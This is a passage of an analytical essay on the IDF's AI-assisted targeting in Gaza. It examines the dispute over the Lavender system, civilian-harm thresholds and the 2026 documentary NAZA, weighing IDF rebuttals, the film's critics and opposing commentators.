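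Schmitt agrees that unquestioning acceptance would be "especially troubling", but he also expects the opposite mistake. In his experience, people in combat often trust their own judgment over a machine's, and commanders dislike giving up control. This is plausible for a commander deciding whether to strike, but less so for a junior intelligence officer who has a long list of names and, according to Abraham's sources, an order to treat the machine's markings as decisions. Senior IDF officers also debated whether the tools' recommendations received enough scrutiny, according to the Jerusalem Post's summary of the Washington Post's investigation.

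An analyst can resist a bad recommendation only if he can see what is wrong with it. The IDF says that analysts examine the basis of Habsora's suggestions, but it makes no such claim about Lavender, presumably because it denies that Lavender suggests targets. Wolf doubts that a human would have time to retrace how a complex system reached its result. He thinks an operator could more realistically look at the person and some of the data and ask whether the result seems right. *The Use of the 'Lavender' in Gaza and the Law of Targeting* (Andersin, 2025) calls for commanders to learn more about how such systems work and for enough time to verify the targets, though training would not help much if an analyst had only 20 seconds to check each one.

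### What the commander knew

The IDF said in April 2024 that a commander must judge a strike's proportionality on what he knows beforehand, "naturally not on the basis of its results in hindsight". This is a fair statement of the law, and it means that a high death toll does not prove a violation. A commander who reasonably expected a building to be empty has not broken the rule, even if a family was inside.

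The current paper refers to "all reasonably available information", a slightly stricter standard than the information a commander happens to have, so the quality of his estimates matters. In May 2024 Human Rights Watch found data in the source code of the military's evacuation website, apparently published by mistake. The data divided Gaza into 620 blocks and included population figures consistent with a ten-year-old census. Human Rights Watch could not confirm what the military used the data for, but the data resembled descriptions of systems for tracking evacuations and projecting civilian harm. Some of those systems reportedly locate people through cell towers, which is imprecise, especially after power cuts and damage to the network. A commander relying on such estimates could sincerely believe that a crowded area was nearly empty. The Forward reported the New York Times's finding that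 the army used contested methods to assess the risk to civilians.

A fighter's rank doesn't affect whether he is a lawful target. But killing a junior fighter normally brings a smaller military advantage than killing a senior commander, so it justifies less harm to the people around him. The defense that any member is a lawful target therefore doesn't settle whether bombing his family home is legal.

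### Whether the policy changed

In April 2024 the IDF said that its "legal practice and policy" on attacking members of armed groups "did not change during the course of the war". Abraham's sources had described a large change, in which the army began marking junior operatives as targets in their homes. The New York Times reported a similar change in December 2024. According to The Jerusalem Post, an order of October 7 let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian deaths in a strike for the first time. Country News summarized the order as letting the army strike rank-and-file militants at home among relatives and neighbors, rather than only when they were alone outside.

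Both accounts can be true. The IDF distinguishes international law from the "additional restrictions" in its own regulations and orders. If the law always allowed attacks on junior fighters, and the army had avoided them as a matter of policy, it could drop that restriction without changing its view of the law. The military later told the Times that its rules of engagement had changed but its methods remained lawful. That reply makes the distinction clearer than the April statement, from which a reader could easily conclude that nothing important had changed.

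The limit of 20 is also ambiguous. It could have been the most an officer could approve without asking a superior, with each strike below it still assessed separately, which would be compatible with the IDF's procedure. But two of Abraham's sources described fixed allowances for junior militants, and those would be the categorical approach that the IDF says it forbids.

Dropping a policy restriction can have legal consequences even if the law stays the same. It gives analysts many more people to verify and exposes families to strikes with less military advantage. It also raises a question about precautions, since the army had previously waited until these people were alone. The IDF could argue that waiting was practical for a few targets but not for tens of thousands, and the law does allow it to consider what is practical. But it would then be defending a change in practice that it did not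 acknowledge in its April statement.

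## The dispute over the film NAZA, September to December 2026

Yuval Abraham returned to the subject in *NAZA*, an 80-minute documentary he directed with Rachel Szor. The Guardian produced it with JW Films. It premiered at the Venice Film Festival on September 10, 2026, and won the Special Jury Prize. According to Screen Daily, the film consists of interviews with 24 Israeli intelligence officers and soldiers, held at night on rooftops in Tel Aviv. Darkness hides their faces, and the filmmakers altered their voices.

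The film's title is the army's Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. According to The National (2026), an interviewee explains in the film that soldiers also use it as a unit, so a bombing that kills 15 civilians is "15 Naza". Another line from the interviews is "Twenty Naza became a benchmark." Time Out (2026) reported the claim that the rules of engagement allowed the army to kill 20 civilians for one Hamas suspect. The interviewees also describe AI-assisted targeting and phone tracking. The IDF interpreted the film as alleging that AI had autonomously generated tens of thousands of human targets, which the army then struck.

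The film is not fully independent confirmation of the 2024 reports, since the same journalist and newspaper are behind it and some of the six original officers may be among the 24. But it may include people who know the software better. According to the synopsis in La Biennale di Venezia's *Naza* (2026), the film includes testimony from those who "designed and operated" the army's systems, and someone who designed Lavender would know whether it rates people.

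### The statement of September 11

The IDF replied the day after the premiere and rejected the allegations "categorically". It objected that nobody could verify who the interviewees were, or even whether they had served in the IDF. It also said the interviewees had made claims about military strategy "clearly beyond the knowledge of junior-level soldiers" and described situations in which Intelligence Directorate soldiers would not have been involved.

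These objections are hard to reconcile. If the IDF could not tell whether the interviewees had served, it could not know that they were junior. It also reminded them that soldiers who witness a violation must report it, which assumes they were soldiers.

On AI, the IDF said that only human personnel make decisions about "the selection and approval of strikes", and it linked to its paper on data technologies. This denial is much narrower than its April 2024 statement that it had no AI system that tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist. An army could use such a system and still leave the selection and approval of strikes to people.

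The IDF had not seen the film, so it was responding to press coverage. Columbia Journalism Review's *Collateral Damage* (2026) cited a Haaretz report that, for the same reason, the military had not decided whether to open an investigation. Senior officers were frustrated that the filmmakers had not shared the film, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI*.

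The witnesses' anonymity is a weakness because viewers can't judge their rank, access or motives. But the reaction to the film shows why they wanted to stay anonymous. The chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, said the army would examine legal action against "those involved", and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu proposed revoking the citizenship of people who defame Israeli soldiers.

### The seven stages

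On September 24 a military official, also unnamed, gave a fuller answer in i24NEWS's *‘NAZA’ documentary misrepresents Gaza targeting process* (2026). The official had not seen the full film either, and relied on viewers' accounts, a representative who had attended a screening, press coverage and the filmmakers' public statements. According to the official, targeting has seven stages:

1. Intelligence analysis: analysts gather and cross-reference different sources.
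2. Intelligence verification: a separate intelligence officer verifies the material and decides whether to designate a target.
3. Operational planning: staff from outside intelligence choose the munitions, the timing and the desired effect.
4. Legal review: independent military lawyers assess the plan, and may impose conditions or send it back.
5. Command decision: operational commanders weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage, then approve, restrict or reject the strike.
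6. Real-time assessment: staff check further surveillance or intelligence just before the strike, and may change or cancel it.
7. Post-strike review: a separate unit assesses the outcome.

The official claimed that all the interviewees had worked in intelligence analysis and had no access to anything after that stage, so they could describe only preliminary material and had to guess at the rest.

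This is a poor answer to the allegations about AI. Analysts use Lavender during intelligence analysis, so the soldiers who worked at that stage are the right people to ask how closely anyone examined its markings. They may not know how carefully the separate officer verified their work. But after that officer has designated a man as a target, the remaining steps mostly concern how to strike him and whether the harm to others is acceptable. A lawyer or commander might still question the identification, though probably only if something in the file looked wrong.

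The argument is much stronger against the film's casualty figures. The official said an analyst might record a high estimate of civilian deaths and assume that the strike went ahead on that basis. Planners could then have aimed at a smaller part of the building, changed the weapon or the timing, or received new evacuation data, so the commander would never have used the estimate the analyst remembered.

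The claim that the interviewees saw only the beginning is disputed. Zlochin (2026), who defends the IDF in the Jewish Chronicle article *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel*, reports that the Guardian replied on October 1 that they included people involved in intelligence, operations and final authorization. Zlochin pointed out that the Guardian's own coverage had mostly presented them as intelligence personnel, and that the filmmakers described most of them as intelligence officers "working behind screens". The claim is probably true of most of the interviewees. The IDF softened the official's "all" on October 1, saying that the interviewees "usually" refer to the initial stages.

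Zlochin cites Yair Miron, a reserve lieutenant colonel who published a rebuttal of the film based on his experience of strike discussions during the war. Miron has the advantage of speaking under his own name. But if commanders' intelligence reports did not identify which recommendations came from an algorithm, as the Washington Post's sources said, an officer who worked later in the process could sit through many careful discussions of a strike without learning how the target had been chosen.

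### An approval threshold or a permission

The official also denied that the army had allowed a set number of civilian deaths for junior and senior militants. The official thought the interviewee who described such numbers had probably confused them with a threshold above which a higher level of command must give approval.

Suppose the threshold is 20. A mid-ranking officer may then decide on a strike expected to kill 12 civilians, but must refer one expected to kill 25 to a superior. The threshold determines only who decides. The officer must still refuse the smaller strike if 12 deaths would be excessive for that target, and the superior may approve the larger one.

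The distinction is legally important, and a junior analyst could easily miss it. But the numbers in the film differ by target, and the IDF's October rebuttal quoted them as 20 civilians for a junior operative and 200 for a senior commander. If these were thresholds, someone had decided in advance how much civilian harm a target's rank could justify before a superior had to review the strike. The Jerusalem Post has reported that the IDF sometimes sets a "minimal formula" for acceptable civilian deaths per Hamas official, though never as an automatic approval. That report supports the official's position on automatic approval, but it also suggests that the interviewees did not invent the numbers.

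If officers approve almost every strike below the threshold of 20, soldiers in the target room will reasonably come to think of 20 as the number they are allowed. Records of how many such strikes officers rejected would show whether this happened, but the IDF has not published any.

Neither reading offers much protection to a man Lavender has wrongly marked. The estimate includes the civilians around him but not him, because the army believes he is a militant. The commander then weighs their expected deaths against a military advantage that killing him would not bring.

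### The seven points of October 1

The IDF published its formal rebuttal on October 1. Ben Kimon (2026), in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*, listed its seven points. The IDF said that:

1. its directives distinguish between militants and civilians;
2. it never planned, approved or carried out a strike expected to kill anything close to 500 civilians;
3. AI has "never independently selected targets to strike";
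4. its directives never granted automatic authorization for strikes that put a fixed number of civilians at risk;
5. Lavender is "not a database of targets approved to strike", but one that assists intelligence analysts;
6. its directives do not let an evacuation warning serve as authorization to disregard the civilians who remain;
7. it assesses the results of its strikes, and these assessments have led to reviews of hundreds of incidents.

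The third point is probably true, but like the IDF's earlier denials of autonomy, it does not address the officers' account of cursory checks. Some coverage of the film did give grounds for this reply. For example, the headline of Tech Times UK's *New Venice Documentary 'NAZA' Exposes Israel's Targeting Systems in Gaza* (2026) included the phrase "AI Picks Who Dies".

The fifth point closely follows the IDF's wording of April 2024. Like that wording, it does not explain how Lavender chose its candidates or how much work it took to turn a candidate into a target.

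The official interviewed in September had gone somewhat further, saying that the army does not use AI to produce lists of targets. This claim also depends on the meaning of "target". In the IDF's usage, a person becomes a target when an intelligence officer designates him, so a ranked list of suspects would not count as a list of targets.

The IDF's seventh point answers the report that it had stopped assessing damage after strikes on junior militants. The IDF said its assessments had prompted hundreds of reviews. That is few compared with the 15,000 targets the army said it had struck in the first five weeks, but the number of assessments could be far larger than the number of reviews. The IDF did not say how many of the reviews concerned men whom analysts had misidentified.

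The IDF had better grounds for complaining about how the filmmakers worked. The filmmakers had not presented their allegations to the military before the premiere and declined to provide a copy of the film afterward, according to i24NEWS's *'The tragic consequences of war do not justify distorting the facts'* (2026). The IDF therefore relied again on its representative's account of a screening. It also said the film cites no military directives or records from the time, and gives no targets, dates, locations or casualty figures for the strikes it describes.

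Without a date or a place, the IDF cannot investigate an alleged strike, and nobody else can check its answer. But the main allegation about Lavender is about routine practice, and the IDF does not need the date of any strike to say how long analysts usually spent on a name in October 2023 or what evidence they had to see. It could also publish its full targeting procedure, perhaps except for technical details that would help Hamas.

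The Guardian answered that the film's team had spoken to more than 100 sources, according to Arab News' *‘NAZA’ team spoke to more than 100 sources for film* (2026). The Guardian later said it had checked the testimony against leaked classified documents, investigations of individual strikes and other confidential sources. This is a serious method, but the Guardian produced the film it is vouching for, and the public has to take the documents on trust.

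The exchange continued when the Guardian put the film online for free on December 7. The IDF repeated that AI tools had never selected targets autonomously and that commanders decide on strikes, according to i24NEWS's *IDF disputes allegations in documentary NAZA* (2026). The IDF also said the interviews dealt mainly with early intelligence gathering. The Guardian again replied that some interviewees had taken part in final approval.

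i24NEWS noted that the military had yet to say how often officers overrode recommendations from AI tools. That figure would be very informative. If about a tenth of Lavender's list was wrong, analysts who examined it properly should have rejected something like a tenth of the names. A rejection rate close to zero would support the officers' account of rubber-stamping. The IDF might object that Lavender makes no recommendations to override, but it could still count the people in the database whom analysts examined and declined to designate.

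### The film's critics

In *The Real “NAZA”* (2026), Rachel O'Donoghue of HonestReporting, a group that monitors media coverage of Israel, accused the filmmakers of selective quotation, leading questions and conclusions that go beyond what the witnesses establish. She asked why the Guardian had made so little of its evidence public if it had so much. Her first example concerns the International Criminal Court rather than AI. An interviewee says that Israeli operations caused cases to be withdrawn, but the film names no case, complainant or date.

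Her criticism of the film is fair. But the allegations about Lavender also rest on Abraham's 2024 article, the Washington Post's sources and Col. Yoav's lecture, which poor editing in the film would not undermine.

Sarit Zehavi, a reserve lieutenant colonel who helped develop the IDF's method of estimating civilian harm, objected to the film's premise. She said in a post for the Times of Israel, *The truth about ‘Naza,’ or collateral damage* (2026), that the filmmakers "wholly misinterpreted" an effort to prevent casualties. Zlochin summarized her as arguing that the estimate exists so planners can change the weapon, warn residents or cancel the strike. He added that Western armies make the same calculation under the name "collateral damage estimation", and that the law requires them to consider foreseeable civilian harm.

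Zehavi is right that an army that counts civilians beforehand behaves better than one that doesn't, but whether the count saves anyone depends on what commanders do with it. A planner can use the same estimate as a reason to choose a smaller bomb or as reassurance that the strike is within the limit. Zehavi can speak with authority about why the IDF designed the method, but those reasons are weak evidence of how staff in target rooms used it after October 7.

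Zlochin's figure of around 100 military lawyers, deployed within hours of the Hamas attack, supports the IDF's case more strongly. At an average of about 430 targets a day over the first five weeks, each lawyer would have had four or five a day, few enough for a real review.

Three Israelis, Lt. Col. Roi Danino, Hagai Gutman and Ariel Averbuch, responded with the film *NAZA: The Real Story*. It features active intelligence officers and frontline commanders who appear openly, along with declassified recordings and captured Hamas manuals, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli filmmakers launch counter-documentary to rebut ‘NAZA’*. The directors focus on Hamas's use of civilian areas, how the presence of hostages limited troops, and the security risks of delivering aid.

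The first of these subjects bears on the checking of Lavender's markings, though none of them is about the checking itself. The directors use the captured material to argue that Hamas deliberately fights in civilian clothes and keeps weapons in family homes. Such practices would help explain why the army looked for militants in houses. They would also make it harder to tell a militant from his neighbor, which is a reason to check each name more carefully.

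### Neustein's defense from necessity

Amy Neustein, who has co-edited a book on forensic speaker recognition, defended Lavender on different grounds from the IDF. In *On the AI-Driven Targeting System in Gaza*, Neustein (2026) argued that Israel had no time for slow methods because Hamas held more than 240 hostages, Israel faced enemies on several other fronts, and its allies were pressing it to finish quickly. American forces in Afghanistan could vet individual targets over months or years, but Israel needed tens of thousands of targets within weeks, and human analysts could not cross-reference phone logs, surveillance footage and faces fast enough. Without Lavender, she wrote, the army would have had to give up individual targeting and flatten whole areas.

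Neustein accepts the description that the IDF rejects. She calls Lavender "combatant-targeting" software that turns mass intelligence into "actionable targets", and she writes of the "automation of warfare in Gaza". She is an outside commentator, so her wording does not confirm the reports. But her defense is hard to reconcile with the IDF's. If analysts independently examined every person, as the IDF maintains, Lavender could have removed most of the human bottleneck only if those checks were short.

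Her argument about time pressure best supports using software to search and sort intelligence. It is a much weaker justification for a 20-second check, because the soldiers in the target factory could have spent far longer on each name and still finished within days. The officers also said that automatic use was approved about two weeks into the war, so outside pressure would have had to build very quickly to force that approval.

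Neustein also argues that human targeting suffers from prejudice and error. That is true, but Lavender learned from examples that people had labeled, so it could reproduce their mistakes on a larger scale.

### Ben Daniel's reply

A week before the film's free release, +972 published *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026), an essay that disputes both the IDF's defense and, in effect, Neustein's. It begins with a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war, as Yedioth Ahronoth later reported it. Herzi Halevi, then chief of staff, said the air force had struck 1,500 targets. Netanyahu asked why not 5,000, and Halevi answered that the army did not have that many approved targets. "I don't care about targets," Netanyahu replied, and told him to bring down buildings.

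Ben Daniel argues that AI closed the gap between what the government wanted and what the army's procedures could supply. He writes that when soldiers approve targets in seconds, a human signature on each strike "tells us remarkably little" about who is dying or why. This challenges the central point of the IDF's replies, nearly all of which rely on a person making the decision.

The argument applies only where approval took seconds. The Washington Post's sources described checks lasting from three minutes to five hours, and a signature after five hours of work reflects substantial review.

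Ben Daniel and Neustein agree that AI let the army produce targets faster than people could. Neustein thinks that without it Israel would have bombed less selectively, while Ben Daniel thinks Israel could not have killed on this scale. The cabinet story partly supports both views. Halevi's answer suggests that the need for approved targets held the army back, while Netanyahu's suggests that he was ready to bomb without them. Ben Daniel also cites a United Nations satellite analysis that found damage to about 78 percent of Gaza's buildings by July 2025. Individual targeting did not spare Gaza widespread destruction, although ground fighting and demolitions caused some of the damage.

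The pace of the strikes only partly supports his claim that AI made the scale possible. The army struck 15,000 targets in 35 days, more than twice the total for the 51-day war of 2014, so the daily rate was about three times as high. But the rate was even higher in the first 48 hours, at 750 a day, before the reported approval of Lavender's lists. The army could begin with targets it had prepared before the war. AI would have mattered more for supplying new targets once those ran out.

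Ben Daniel's last argument would hold even if analysts checked every name carefully. The law of war applies to attacks one at a time, he writes, so thousands of strikes can each be lawful while together they kill an enormous number of civilians. More accurate software does not solve this, and may worsen it by making more strikes look justified. A defender of the IDF could reply that the law sets no limit on total civilian deaths, which would answer the legal charge but not his criticism of the law itself.
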